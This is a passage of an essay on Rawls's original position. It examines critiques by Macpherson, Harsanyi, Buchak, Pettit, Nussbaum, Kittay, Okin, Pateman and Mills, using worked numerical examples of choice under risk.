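Macpherson made his own criticism in "Rawls's Models of Man and Society", which also appeared in 1973. He argued that Rawls takes class inequality and market incentives as given, much as Macpherson thought Hobbes had taken competition for power as given. Pinkard (1980), in *Models Of The Person*, quotes the argument's central question, whether Rawls's just society is what it is "because his model of man is a bourgeois model". Pinkard shares Macpherson's aim but thinks his argument fails at certain crucial points, and sets out to give it a stronger defence.

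The charge about class has some basis in the text. Rawls identifies the worst-off group partly by people's family and class origins, and he suggests the unskilled worker as a possible reference point. But a theorist can take class into account in order to object to it. Rawls's principles would not require a society to keep classes if it could do without them and leave nobody poorer.

Rawls does not favour capitalism as such either. In his 1990 preface, he says that his principles include no natural right to own the means of production, and he leaves each country to choose between liberal socialism and what he calls a property-owning democracy. A property-owning democracy uses laws on inheritance and education to spread capital and skills widely from the start, whereas a welfare state lets a few people own most of the capital and then helps those who fall behind. Koppelman (2022), in *Rawls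 and the Market Economy*, says that Rawls thought capitalism inherently unjust, with or without a welfare state. According to *The Politics of Reticent Socialism* (2018), many socialist commentators have missed this.

Macpherson's point about incentives is harder to answer. Suppose a skilled weaver and a labourer would each get 50 units under equal pay. If the weaver can earn more, she works harder, and she gets 80 while the labourer gets 60. Rawls's principle permits the inequality because the labourer gains 10 units. But together they now produce 140, so if the weaver worked as hard for equal pay, each would get 70 and the labourer would be better off than under the unequal arrangement. The inequality is necessary only because she will not make the extra effort for 70.

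G. A. Cohen later developed an objection of this kind. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, Rawls seems to treat some incentives as necessary for helping the worst off, and so permits unjust inequalities. The theory counts the weaver's demand for higher pay among the general facts that the parties know. The demand might be a fact about human beings, or she might have learned it in a society that pays people by results. Rawls can apply his principle to her society without deciding which is true, but he needs an answer before he can say that the parties, who know nothing about their society, should expect people to behave as she does.

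Macpherson might have been expected to welcome the Aristotelian principle, because it comes very close to John Stuart Mill's view of man, which he admired. *Abstractions and Political Theory* quotes Macpherson's description of that view, on which a human being is essentially someone who develops and enjoys his capacities, and not a consumer. Rawls's psychology therefore describes people who want to develop their capacities, for example by playing chess, but the parties go by his index, which gives them a larger income. Forrester (2022), in *Liberalism and Social Theory after John Rawls*, makes a more historical version of the same complaint about the liberal egalitarian philosophy that followed Rawls. She argues that its picture of society belongs to postwar liberalism and cannot account for what has happened since the neoliberal changes of the late twentieth century.

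### A believer who wants less

Rawls's first reply to such cases was already in his book. He admits that when the veil lifts, some people may not want more primary goods "for religious or other reasons". He says it is still rational for the parties to ask for more, because nobody has to accept more than he wants.

Suppose a woman belongs to a religious community of forty families, who own their land in common and live on 20 units of income each. She has vowed to stay for life. She regards the freedom to revise her faith as a temptation and doesn't want it.

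The reply works fairly well for income, because nobody forces her to keep it. If just institutions would give her family 60 units, she can give 40 of them to the poor and live as before. High wages outside may still draw away the young people the community depends on, as the farmer found with his neighbours.

It works much less well for freedom. She can decide never to leave, but she took a vow to make leaving impossible, and a state that guarantees everyone the liberty to change religion will not enforce that vow. She cannot give up the right to leave, and neither can the other members, whose staying also matters to her. The law must also include a rule about what happens to the land when a family leaves. If each family may take its fortieth share and ten families leave, the community loses a quarter of its fields. If families must leave with nothing, those who have lost their faith may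 be too poor to go. Preferring "more liberty rather than less" does not settle which rule to adopt, since each gives one side more control over its own life.

Rawls could make a better argument than the one he gives here. The woman has a daughter who took no vow and no longer believes. A law that lets people leave would deprive the mother of an enforceable vow, but she would keep her faith, her friends and most of her way of life. The daughter would lose control over nearly everything if the law held her to the community. A party who could be either of them has reason to protect the daughter because she stands to lose more, even if he gives the mother's wishes full weight.

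The mother would reject the comparison because it measures both losses by what happens to people in this life. If she is right about God, her daughter has far more to lose by leaving than by staying.

### Two moral powers

According to the foreword to a reprint of the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, criticism led Rawls to reconsider the nature and justification of primary goods. He began revising the account for a German translation in 1975 and gave a fuller version in "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982). In his 1990 preface, Rawls says the original book left unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of the natural facts of human psychology alone or also because of a moral ideal of the person, and he adopts the second view.

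On this account, citizens have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them act on principles of justice and apply them to their institutions. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which lets them form, revise and rationally pursue an idea of what makes life worthwhile. Citizens have higher-order interests in developing and using both powers. Primary goods are what they need to do this as free and equal members of society who cooperate over a whole life. Rawls says these goods meet people's needs as citizens "as opposed to their preferences and desires".

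This reply answers several of the earlier objections. It no longer matters that some monks are content with very little, because Rawls isn't predicting what people will want. He also doesn't need the Aristotelian principle to explain why everyone would prefer a larger income. He can tell the woman in the religious community that the right to leave is on the list because citizens need it, whether or not she wants it.

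But he has only moved the contingent content from psychology into a moral ideal, where readers can see it and argue about it. The woman can agree that she has the capacity to revise her beliefs, since she knows people who have lost theirs, but she denies that she has a higher-order interest in using it. For her it is more like the capacity to break a promise, which she also has and hopes never to use.

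The change also fits awkwardly with the rest of the revised edition, where Rawls still says that rational plans and general facts must account for the list without any appeal to the constraints of justice. The ideal of free and equal citizens is close enough to his principle of equal basic liberties to make the parties' choice of that principle much less surprising, though his argument is not strictly circular, because the ideal is not itself a principle of justice. A critic who doubts the principle will probably doubt the ideal too.

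Rawls seems willing to accept this. In the same preface he hopes that his theory expresses part of the common core of the democratic tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he revised the role of political philosophy to suit modern societies, in which people will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. This is close to what Pettit had recommended in 1974. Rawls had compared his method to that of a linguist who states the rules behind a native speaker's sense of grammar. Pettit replied that such rules describe only one language, and that Rawls had likewise described only the sense of justice shared by people in Western democracies. Pettit did not object to this, and thought Rawls's only mistake was to claim he had done more.

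Readers who accept the ideal of free and equal citizens may still wonder how much income it supports. In the original argument, the parties had reason to want as much as possible because they might turn out to have expensive plans. Needs are different, because a limited income can be enough to meet them. If 40 units a year are enough for a citizen to get an education, take part in politics and think seriously about how to live, her two moral powers give her no obvious reason to want 90. She may have reason to object to others having 900, since they could use it to control politics, but that is an argument for limiting their wealth. The difference principle, however, sets no point at which the worst off have enough.

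## How the parties choose when they do not know who they will be

The parties want primary goods, but because they may end up anywhere in society, they must also decide how much to risk for more of them. Rationality in Rawls's narrow sense doesn't determine how to weigh a good chance of wealth against a small chance of misery, so the theorist has to supply a further rule. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what self-interested people would choose without knowing their own positions, but they supplied different rules, and Harsanyi's parties chose utilitarianism.

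### Four rules and three societies

Suppose the parties must choose one of three societies. Each has three groups of equal size, and the numbers measure how well life goes for the members of each group.

| Society | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| C | 7 | 15 | 29 |

A party who wants the highest average chooses A, because the averages are 60/3 = 20 for A, 36/3 = 12 for B and 51/3 = 17 for C. If he follows maximin, he compares only the worst-off groups and chooses B, where that group's level is 8, compared with 7 and 2 in the other two.

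He could also choose the society with the highest average among those that keep everyone at or above some floor. With a floor of 5, he would rule out A and choose C, whose average of 17 is higher than B's 12. His choice depends on the floor, since he would choose A with a floor of 2 and B with a floor of 7.5.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a rule that lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes without ignoring the rest. The party starts with the worst level, which he is sure of getting. He then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is his chance of getting at least that much. If w, m and b are the levels of the worst-off, middle and best-off groups, and he has an equal chance of joining each, the value of a society is

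w + r(2/3) × (m − w) + r(1/3) × (b − m).

The function r describes his attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², the two weights are 4/9 and 1/9, and the values are:

- A: 2 + (4/9 × 18) + (1/9 × 18) = 12.0
- B: 8 + (4/9 × 4) + (1/9 × 4) = 10.2
- C: 7 + (4/9 × 8) + (1/9 × 14) = 12.1

So he chooses C by a small margin. The two older rules are special cases of this one. The formula gives the average if r(p) = p, and maximin if r(p) is 0 for every p below 1.

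In all these cases, the parties are equally ignorant and choose among the same societies. In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) points out that instrumental rationality alone does not determine which of these rules the parties should use. It requires them to choose one option over another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some, but none of the three societies meets that test against either of the others.

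Chung argues that when people differ enough in their productive abilities, utilitarian institutions give everyone more well-being than Rawls's principles do. This can happen only because Rawls's principles do not simply maximise the well-being of the worst off. The parties could then choose between the two without any attitude to risk, but they would have to know that they were choosing for such an economy.

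### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi published his version of the idea in 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's first paper on the subject. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) explains it with a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist. His preference is personal, and it would be a moral judgment only if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of being anyone in either of them.

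If a party has an equal chance of being any of n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, his expected utility is u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n, which is the average. A party who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the society with the highest average. Any doubt about this conclusion must be about the equal chances or the rule of maximising expected utility.

Harsanyi gives two defences of equal chances. One is the principle of indifference, by which a person with no evidence should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The other is the moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight in advance. The moral defence is better, because it does not treat ignorance as evidence. But a critic of utilitarianism can accept that everyone's interests matter equally and still deny that a gain of 18 for a rich man makes up for a loss of 5 for a poor one. Rawls objected that the appeal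 to equal likelihoods is an indirect way of stipulating the utilitarian principle.

Harsanyi defends maximising expected utility with theorems showing that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if he were doing so. He adds that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to think about them. A person who freely chooses a bet paying $100 if a candidate wins over one paying $100 if the candidate loses is treating a win as at least as likely as a loss. Similarly, he says, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so.

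The three societies show what he means. Suppose a party thinks he has a chance q of joining the worst-off group and divides the remaining chance evenly between the other two groups. If he goes by expected utility, he prefers B to C only when q is above 8/9, which is far higher than the worst-off group's one-third share of the population. Making C better for its middle and best-off groups would move this threshold closer to 1, but a party who follows maximin would choose B regardless.

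Harsanyi gives the example of a man in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he must fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he must stay in New York, however small the risk and however much he wants the better job, and by the same reasoning he could never cross a street.

Harsanyi's party must also compare the lives of people with different tastes. To work out the average, he imagines having each person's preferences as well as that person's income and health. Harsanyi thinks this makes sense because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would want what that person wants. This is a fairly plausible claim about all human beings. It might explain why a monk and a banker want different things, but the party still needs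 a way to compare the monk's satisfaction with the banker's.

Rawls's deeper objection was that a party who is equally willing to take on anyone's aims has none that he counts as his own. Rawls calls such parties "bare-persons". The parties in Rawls's theory do not know what their aims are, but they know that they have some and want to protect them. A devout woman might agree with Rawls. She wants to be free to practise her religion, and it would not comfort her to know that she would have been just as satisfied if she had been an atheist.

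### When caution is rational

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. He even supplied an example, in which one option pays either 0 or n and the other pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, maximin recommends the second option, giving up a chance of 1,000 to avoid losing a thousandth. He argued that the rule becomes reasonable in situations with three features, and that the original position has all of them to a high degree:

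1. The person choosing has no secure basis for estimating probabilities.
2. He cares very little about what he might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that he could hardly accept.

Rawls and Harsanyi argued mostly about the first condition, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that it plays only a minor role. The other two conditions support caution more strongly, and whether they hold depends on what the numbers measure.

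If the numbers are incomes and 8 buys everything a party really cares about, he can count any income above 8 as 8. The averages are then 6 for A, 8 for B and about 7.7 for C, so he chooses B even by Harsanyi's rule. Harsanyi says maximin gives sensible results only in cases like this, where it more or less agrees with expected utility.

Suppose instead that a person can live decently on 5 but still has good reasons to want more. The third condition now rules out A, where the worst off get 2, but not C. A party who chose B over C would gain 1 if he joined the worst-off group, but would lose 3 in the middle group and 13 in the best-off group, even though he could live decently in any of C's groups. Rawls's conditions then support an income floor rather than maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that maximin is not a rational strategy when the alternative combines average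 utility with guaranteed liberties, opportunities and a social minimum, and that Rawls needs other arguments for the difference principle.

The case for caution is much stronger for basic liberties. Rawls says that someone who would gamble the right to practise his religion for a chance of extra benefits does not take his beliefs seriously. Even someone who likes taking risks, such as a keen gambler, has reason to protect his liberty, because he might otherwise be born into a repressive society that forbids gambling. This is a good argument because it assumes only that he has some way of life he would want to be free to pursue.

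Rawls also appeals to what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties are making a permanent agreement, and they must expect to keep it wherever they end up. A member of the worst-off group in A would have to accept a level of 2 for life so that others could have 20 or 38, and Rawls doubts that anyone could promise this in good faith. He makes a similar argument about justifying the choice to one's descendants, which Harsanyi turns against him. Harsanyi says that if the original position had really happened, everyone except the worst off could complain about an ancestor who had given the worst off too much priority.

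Harsanyi illustrates his complaint about the difference principle with two patients who have pneumonia when there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the dying man because he is worse off, whereas most people would give it to the man it could restore to health.

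Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's decisions. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence inept and asked how many people a situation must involve before its morality changes. Rawls could answer that his distinction depends on the kind of decision, not the number of people, because institutions shape people's prospects over their whole lives. But a national health service is such an institution, and it must decide whether to give priority to the sickest patients or to those whom treatment would help most.

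Neither Rawls nor Harsanyi persuaded the other. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks this is because their disagreement was never really about decision theory. On his account, Rawls excludes probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. This fits Harsanyi's own moral defence of equal chances. It also means that knowing how rational people choose under uncertainty is not enough to decide between the two theories.

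### Taking risks for a stranger

Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumption that each party has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, but denies that rational people must maximise expected utility. She argues that a person must also decide how far to accept a worse worst case in exchange for a better best case, because this does not follow from how much he values each outcome and how likely he thinks it is. People can reasonably differ about this, just as they differ about what they want.

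Rawls objected that the utilities economists infer from people's bets partly reflect a liking for gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that these utilities show how much people want things. On his view, if a man pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, then $1,000 must be worth at least a thousand times as much to him as $5. On Buchak's theory, if the man is inclined to take risks and his risk function r(p) is the square root of p, the prize need be worth only about 32 times as much. His purchase could reflect either a strong desire for the prize or a willingness to take risks, so Rawls was right to be suspicious of the inferred utilities.

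Buchak still has to give the parties one attitude to risk, and she bases it on how we choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would give mild relief for a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. A person might reasonably risk heat on his own shoulder, but Buchak thinks he should use ice on someone whose preferences he does not know. Her general rule is to choose for such a person as if he had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.

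She then gives this attitude to everyone in the original position. The resulting principle, which she calls relative prioritarianism, gives more weight to people who are worse off than others but some weight to everyone. With r(p) = p², the worst-off, middle and best-off groups in each of the three societies get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

Much depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. If r(p) is p to the power 1.9, the parties choose A. They choose C if the power is 2 or 3, and B if it is 4. Buchak says that someone who never leaves home for fear of an accident is unreasonable, but she admits that there is no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. She also doesn't think the theorist can simply use the attitude to risk that is most common in our society. People tend to overrate small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, so using that attitude would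 give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off.

What the parties think about probabilities can also change the result. Chung describes an argument by Orri Stefansson, who lets the parties prefer gambles with known chances to gambles with unknown ones and arrives at a form of egalitarianism. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), Weithman argues that Buchak's version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

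Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that when Buchak's appeal to the veil is extended to policies with uncertain results, it can recommend a choice that every rational individual opposes.

For example, suppose a poor man has 5 and a rich man has 105. A proposed policy would toss a coin for each of them, leaving the poor man with 0 or 16 and the rich man with 100 or 116. If both have the attitude to risk r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 4 to the poor man and 104 to the rich man, so both would rather keep what they have. A party behind the veil who has the same attitude to risk, and is equally likely to be either man, faces four equally likely results of 0, 16, 100 and 116. The gamble is worth 31 to him, and leaving things alone is worth 30. He therefore chooses a gamble that both men would reject,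 because his uncertainty about who he will be changes how he weighs the uncertainty about the coin.

### Pettit's duellist

In his 1974 article, Pettit grants for the sake of argument that the original position meets Rawls's three conditions. He asks whether maximin would seem rational to someone from an aristocratic society who regrets duelling but often finds it the only reasonable course. Pettit suggests that such a man would divide choices into "the mean and the manly" rather than the prudent and the imprudent. Caution strikes us as rational because people in Western democracies are generally disposed to it.

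The veil hides from each party their own attitude to risk. Rawls says he needs to show only that, given the special features of the situation, it is rational to choose as if one were averse to risk. Pettit replies that this assumes an independent test of what is rational, when we can only test the parties' reasoning by imagining it and seeing whether it convinces us. It may convince us because we are cautious.

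Pettit is right that the veil doesn't remove the theorist's own attitude to risk. But duelling is an awkward example, because the aristocrat may not be taking a chance in the relevant sense. He is certain to lose his honour if he refuses to fight, whereas the worst that can happen if he fights is that he dies with his honour intact. If he prefers death to disgrace, fighting is the maximin choice. He may differ from a cautious modern reader in how he ranks the outcomes, which brings back the earlier worry that a list of primary goods favours some ways of life over others.

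A better example for Pettit would be an aristocrat who agrees with everyone else about how bad serfdom is, but thinks it cowardly to give up a chance of being a lord to avoid it. Rawls's argument about the gambler has some force against this aristocrat, since a serf has few opportunities for daring. Buchak could add that courage is a virtue in someone who risks his own life, but that the parties are also choosing for their descendants. Neither argument depends on the habits of Western democracies. Both support protecting people from serfdom, but they do much less to show that the aristocrat should prefer B to C.

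Pettit finds one situation in which people of any society would probably accept the cautious rule, maximin. If each party knew that he would be in the worst-off group, he would choose B whatever he thought about risk, simply because he disliked coming out worst. But the parties could not all believe this, because each would know that the others believed it too. Rawls had compared maximin to designing a society in which your enemy assigns your place, but he warned that the parties should not reason from that false premise.

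*Biases in choices about fairness* cites two studies in which people who were more averse to risk were also more averse to inequality. One would expect this if people's views about fair distribution partly reflect their attitudes to risk, but the correlation does not show which attitude influences the other, or that whole societies differ as much as Pettit supposes.

### Asking real groups to choose

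In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that Harsanyi and Rawls had disagreed because each tried to work out alone what a group would decide. People in a group bring different experiences and change one another's minds, so a single philosopher may be unable to predict the result. They proposed to put real people in conditions resembling the original position and see what those people chose. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), they and Cheryl Eavey had already begun to test Rawls's predictions that the parties would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle.

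The participants, mostly students in Canada and the United States, met in small groups to discuss principles for distributing income. They could choose to make the lowest income as high as possible, to maximise the average, or to maximise the average with either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A group that wanted a floor also had to set its level. The members knew that each would afterwards draw an income class at random and be paid according to it.

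Groups usually managed to agree, as Rawls had predicted, but hardly any agreed on his principle. Most chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, which would mean choosing C in the three-society example if the floor were 5. Pettit had mentioned a similar rule in 1974, crediting J. E. J. Altham with the suggestion that the parties might maximise average utility after meeting everyone's needs. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the experiments in Poland and published their results in 1991. The average with a floor was again the most popular choice.

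A later experiment, *Decisions behind the veil*, also let participants show support for fair equality of opportunity, Rawls's requirement that everyone have a fair chance to compete for positions. Both this principle and utilitarianism had wide support, and participants gave utilitarianism priority when the two conflicted. This is another disappointing result for Rawls, but it also suggests that what people choose depends partly on the options the experimenter offers them.

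Rawls's parties have more at stake than these participants and know less about themselves, and both differences matter to his argument. A student who draws the lowest income class loses some money and goes home to the life she had before, so the third condition for maximin, that the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes, does not hold. She also knows her religion, her nationality and whether she likes to gamble, and an experimenter cannot take that knowledge away. The random draw makes her impartial about one payment, but not between her way of life and someone else's.

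The experiments make it harder for Rawls to present the difference principle as what anyone would choose in ignorance of his own position, though they do not refute his claim about the parties. If real people in partial ignorance nearly always choose something else, he has to say which feature of the idealised parties changes the result. He can point out that the agreement is permanent or that the stakes are high. These are good reasons for a high guaranteed minimum, but he would still have to explain why the parties should keep giving priority to the worst-off group once everyone in it has enough.

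The Polish results are some evidence against Pettit's suspicion that such choices express the outlook of Western democracies, since Poland had been under communist rule for four decades. Still, the participants in all three countries lived in modern industrial societies. Frohlich and Oppenheimer make the bolder claim that people everywhere share a sense of what is grossly unfair. They give the example of a Chinese peasant before the revolution who had to sell his child to buy aspirin for his sick wife. Readers from almost any society would probably agree that nobody should have to do this, and so would accept some floor. They might disagree about its height, which matters because the parties would choose C with a floor of 5 but B with a floor of 7.5.

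## Who is left out when a trait is made essential

A theorist who gives the parties a contingent taste, such as the farmers' preference for grain over rest, derives the wrong principle for people who lack that taste. Treating some traits as essential does further harm, because those traits also determine whom the agreement protects.

Suppose five of the 100 people in a village need help every day of their lives. Without public care, the other 95 live at a level of 50 and these five at 5. A small tax would pay for care, leaving the 95 at 49 and raising the five to 30. If the parties know that they belong to the 95, they all reject the tax because it leaves them worse off. If they don't know which group they belong to, they accept it, whether they follow maximin (30 against 5) or maximise the average (48.05 against 47.75). The parties who reject the tax need not dislike disabled people, because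 the theorist has already excluded the five by telling the parties that they belong to the 95.

David Hume openly used one of his circumstances of justice to decide who is owed justice. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who live among us but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in this relation to the Indians, and that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery.

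Rawls adopted Hume's circumstances of justice, including the condition that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, but he did not conclude, as Hume did, that those who are much weaker are owed no justice. Even if people need rules of justice only when they are roughly equal in power, the rules could still protect those who are weaker. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that the capacity for a sense of justice is enough to entitle a person to equal justice, and he leaves open whether it is necessary. He instead excludes people by letting the parties to the contract know that their own strength and intelligence fall within the normal range.

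### Citizens who cooperate all their lives

Rawls describes citizens as "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, tests this description against the life of Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha, then in her late twenties, loved music and hugged her parents, but she would never walk, talk or read, and other people had to wash, dress and feed her.

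Nussbaum argues that Rawls could not easily correct the omission, because it comes from the idea of a contract itself. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties make an agreement in order to gain from cooperating with one another.
2. People with this purpose have reason to include only those who will contribute enough to justify their cost.
3. Some people need care that costs more than anything they could produce.
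4. So the parties have no reason to include these people when they choose basic principles.
5. If society helps them later, it does so out of charity and not as a matter of basic justice.

Gauthier accepts the exclusion. He says that such people are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory".

Nussbaum develops the objection that the third premise exaggerates, since many disabled people are productive once they can get into the building. She says architects already design for the limits of typical bodies, and nobody builds stairs that only a giant could climb. Cars and buses are aids to movement too, and wheelchair racers finish marathons faster than runners do. But she thinks a contractarian can answer that rebuilding public space for a small number of people usually costs more than it returns.

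Silvers and Stein (2007) are more optimistic in *Disability and the Social Contract*, where they say most accommodation costs seem negligible and cite the view that a fitting return for a benefit need not match it in kind or amount. If they are right, the third premise covers far fewer people than Nussbaum thinks, though it still covers Sesha, at least if contributions have to be economic.

The first premise describes Gauthier's contract better than Rawls's. Rawls's veil already prevents talented people from using their talents to get better terms, and it could do the same for health. Nussbaum thinks Rawls resists this extension partly because of how he measures who is worst off. If two people each have an income of 40, but one cannot walk and must pay a helper, they still rank as equals by income alone. The economist Amartya Sen has made this point repeatedly. A theorist who also counts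 people's physical condition must judge whether a paralysed person with 40 is worse off than a healthy person with 30, and Rawls wanted to avoid such judgments.

Kittay argues that Rawls's description of people as cooperating fully over a complete life is false of everyone, not only of people like her daughter. She finds that his primary goods do not include care and his moral powers do not include the ability to give and receive it. Yet everyone begins life as an infant, and most people who live long enough need help again. According to Nussbaum, nearly one in four American households in the late 1990s was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Rawls is therefore idealising people by giving them a trait that nobody has, not merely leaving out detail. Kittay proposes a public ethic of care in which society supports carers, as a doula looks after a new mother so that the mother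 can look after her baby. She calls this ethic doulia.

Rawls knew he was leaving people out. He wanted first to find fair terms between citizens who can cooperate normally, and then to see whether the theory could cover other cases. University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls* quotes his later statement that we obviously have a duty to all human beings, however severe their disabilities. He adds that if his theory cannot be extended to these cases, we may have to reject it. He defended universal health care for temporary illness, so that people could return to work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never tried to extend the theory to permanent disability himself, though Norman Daniels's work on health care may be a step towards it.

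Solving a simple case first does no harm if the solution still holds in later cases, but in the village it might not. Suppose the parties consider only the 95 and adopt a principle that gives priority to the income of the poorest worker. A later tax to care for the other five would lower that worker's income from 50 to 49. To pass it, the legislature would have to override a principle of justice for people whose needs the parties did not consider when they chose that principle. Nussbaum similarly objects that the omission misdirects the theory as well as leaving it incomplete.

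### Heads of families

Rawls made the parties heads of families so that they would care about the next generation. In a 1977 article, the philosopher Jane English pointed out that parties who speak for whole families cannot question how a family divides its work. Abbey, in *Feminist Interpretations of John Rawls*, treats the article as the beginning of feminist work on *A Theory of Justice*.

English imagined a rule that makes everyone who bears children also raise them, and assumed that every family gains from its efficiency. Suppose the rule gives a husband 70 units of well-being and his wife 30, while sharing the work would give each 45. Heads of families who judge by the household total choose the rule, since 100 is more than 90. A party who could be either spouse has to consider that the wife gets only 30. If he follows maximin, he chooses to share the work, but if he maximises the average,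 he still chooses the rule, since 50 is more than 45. Hiding the parties' sex therefore makes them consider the wife's share, but whether they reject the rule depends on which principle they use to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* defends Rawls by noting that he wrote of "heads" in the plural, which leaves room for mothers, and that the parties do not know their sex anyway. This answers the charge that all the parties must be men, but not English's objection, because a mother who judges only by her household's total would also choose 100 over 90. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* offers a better answer. It lets Rawls drop the assumption that the parties are heads of families and protect later generations through his other condition, which concerns what the parties would want from earlier generations.

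Okin (2004), in *Justice and Gender*, thinks the difficulty goes beyond one phrase. Rawls lists the family among the major institutions to which justice applies, but he says almost nothing about how his principles apply to it, though he explains how they apply to the others. Yet he relies on families to teach children a sense of justice, and he assumes that family institutions are just. Okin doubts that children will learn fairness in a home where one parent does most of the unpaid work and therefore has less say.

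She still wanted to keep the original position. Her corrected version hides the parties' sex from them, no longer treats them as heads of families, and applies the principles within the household. She argued that the parties would then support subsidised child care, flexible hours and parental leave. For couples in which one person earns and the other does the housework, she proposed that the law divide the wages equally and give both the same standard of living after a divorce. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she means that the parties would choose the same two principles as before, but that these principles rule out traditional family roles. Fair equality of opportunity gives this conclusion some support without appealing to household totals, because the traditional division of labour restricts what women can do outside the home.

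Other feminists thought the original position described isolated, selfish men. Okin replied that a real woman who uses it knows who she is, so she has to imagine the lives of people very unlike her, which takes empathy. This is difficult even for judges, whose profession demands impartiality. Okin cites Nancy Crowe's research on federal appeals, which found that male Republican judges had a 28 per cent probability of voting for a woman bringing a sex discrimination case, against 53 per cent for female Republican judges. The difference suggests that judges find it hard to set their own sex aside, though it does not show which group judged more fairly.

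Rawls eventually answered that he had thought John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* made clear that a liberal theory implied equal justice for women, and that he should have been more explicit. He came to call raising children "socially necessary labour" and said that society should either equalise women's share of it or compensate them. One proposal he mentions would entitle a wife who raises the children to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. But he still denied that his principles of justice apply directly inside the family. They protect a wife because she is a citizen whose basic rights her family cannot take away.

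Okin thought this was not enough. But Rawls's proposal about earnings concedes a good deal, because the law would then divide money between husband and wife. The main thing his principles still don't cover is how a couple freely agree to share the work. A woman may agree to stay at home because she expects to earn less than her husband, and Rawls has to trust that equal opportunities elsewhere will eventually improve her choices.

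### The contract before the contract

The political theorist Carole Pateman thought no correction of this kind would be enough. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), she argues that the classic social contract presupposes women's subordination. Classic contract theorists say that free and equal people come under authority only by agreeing to it, but most of them also say that women are naturally subject to men. Locke, for instance, gives the husband the final say in a marriage as "the abler and the stronger". Women are therefore not among the free individuals who make the social contract. Yet the same theorists say that women enter marriage by contract, which requires the capacity for consent that they have denied women. Pateman concludes that through the original agreement men make themselves one another's equals in public life and secure each man's authority over a woman at home.

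Hobbes is an exception. In his state of nature no man has natural authority over a woman, and a mother has the first claim to rule her child. But he says that commonwealths were mostly founded by fathers, and he does not explain how women lost their equality. Pateman suggests they lost it because a woman with an infant to defend is easier to conquer. Macpherson had looked for similar gaps in Hobbes's account of power.

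Locke does contradict himself, but he may only have failed to apply his own premise. His contradiction doesn't show that every contract theory depends on women's subordination. As Okin notes, Mary Astell had already built on Locke's liberalism to make claims for women, and Mill later extended liberal arguments in the same way.

Pateman also objects that contract theory presents subordination as freedom, and this objection would still apply if women were included. She thinks that a person who treats herself as her own property can sell her obedience, as a worker does to an employer. Giving women the same power to sell themselves does not remove the resulting subordination. Her objection is close to Macpherson's complaint about possessive individualism, and it applies to Locke much more than to Rawls, whose parties choose principles for institutions and do not sell anything.

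### A contract among white men

Drawing on Pateman's work, the philosopher Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that the contract described in European theory was historically an agreement among white men. They recognised one another as full persons and classed everyone else as something less, which licensed conquest, slavery and colonial rule. Mills did not mean that they all literally signed a document. LitCharts' *Charles W. Mills Quotes in The Racial Contract* includes his statement that all whites benefit from the contract, though some are not signatories to it. The contract also governed what people believed, through what Mills calls an epistemology of ignorance. A signatory had to learn "to see the world wrongly", with the assurance that white authorities would confirm his mistakes.

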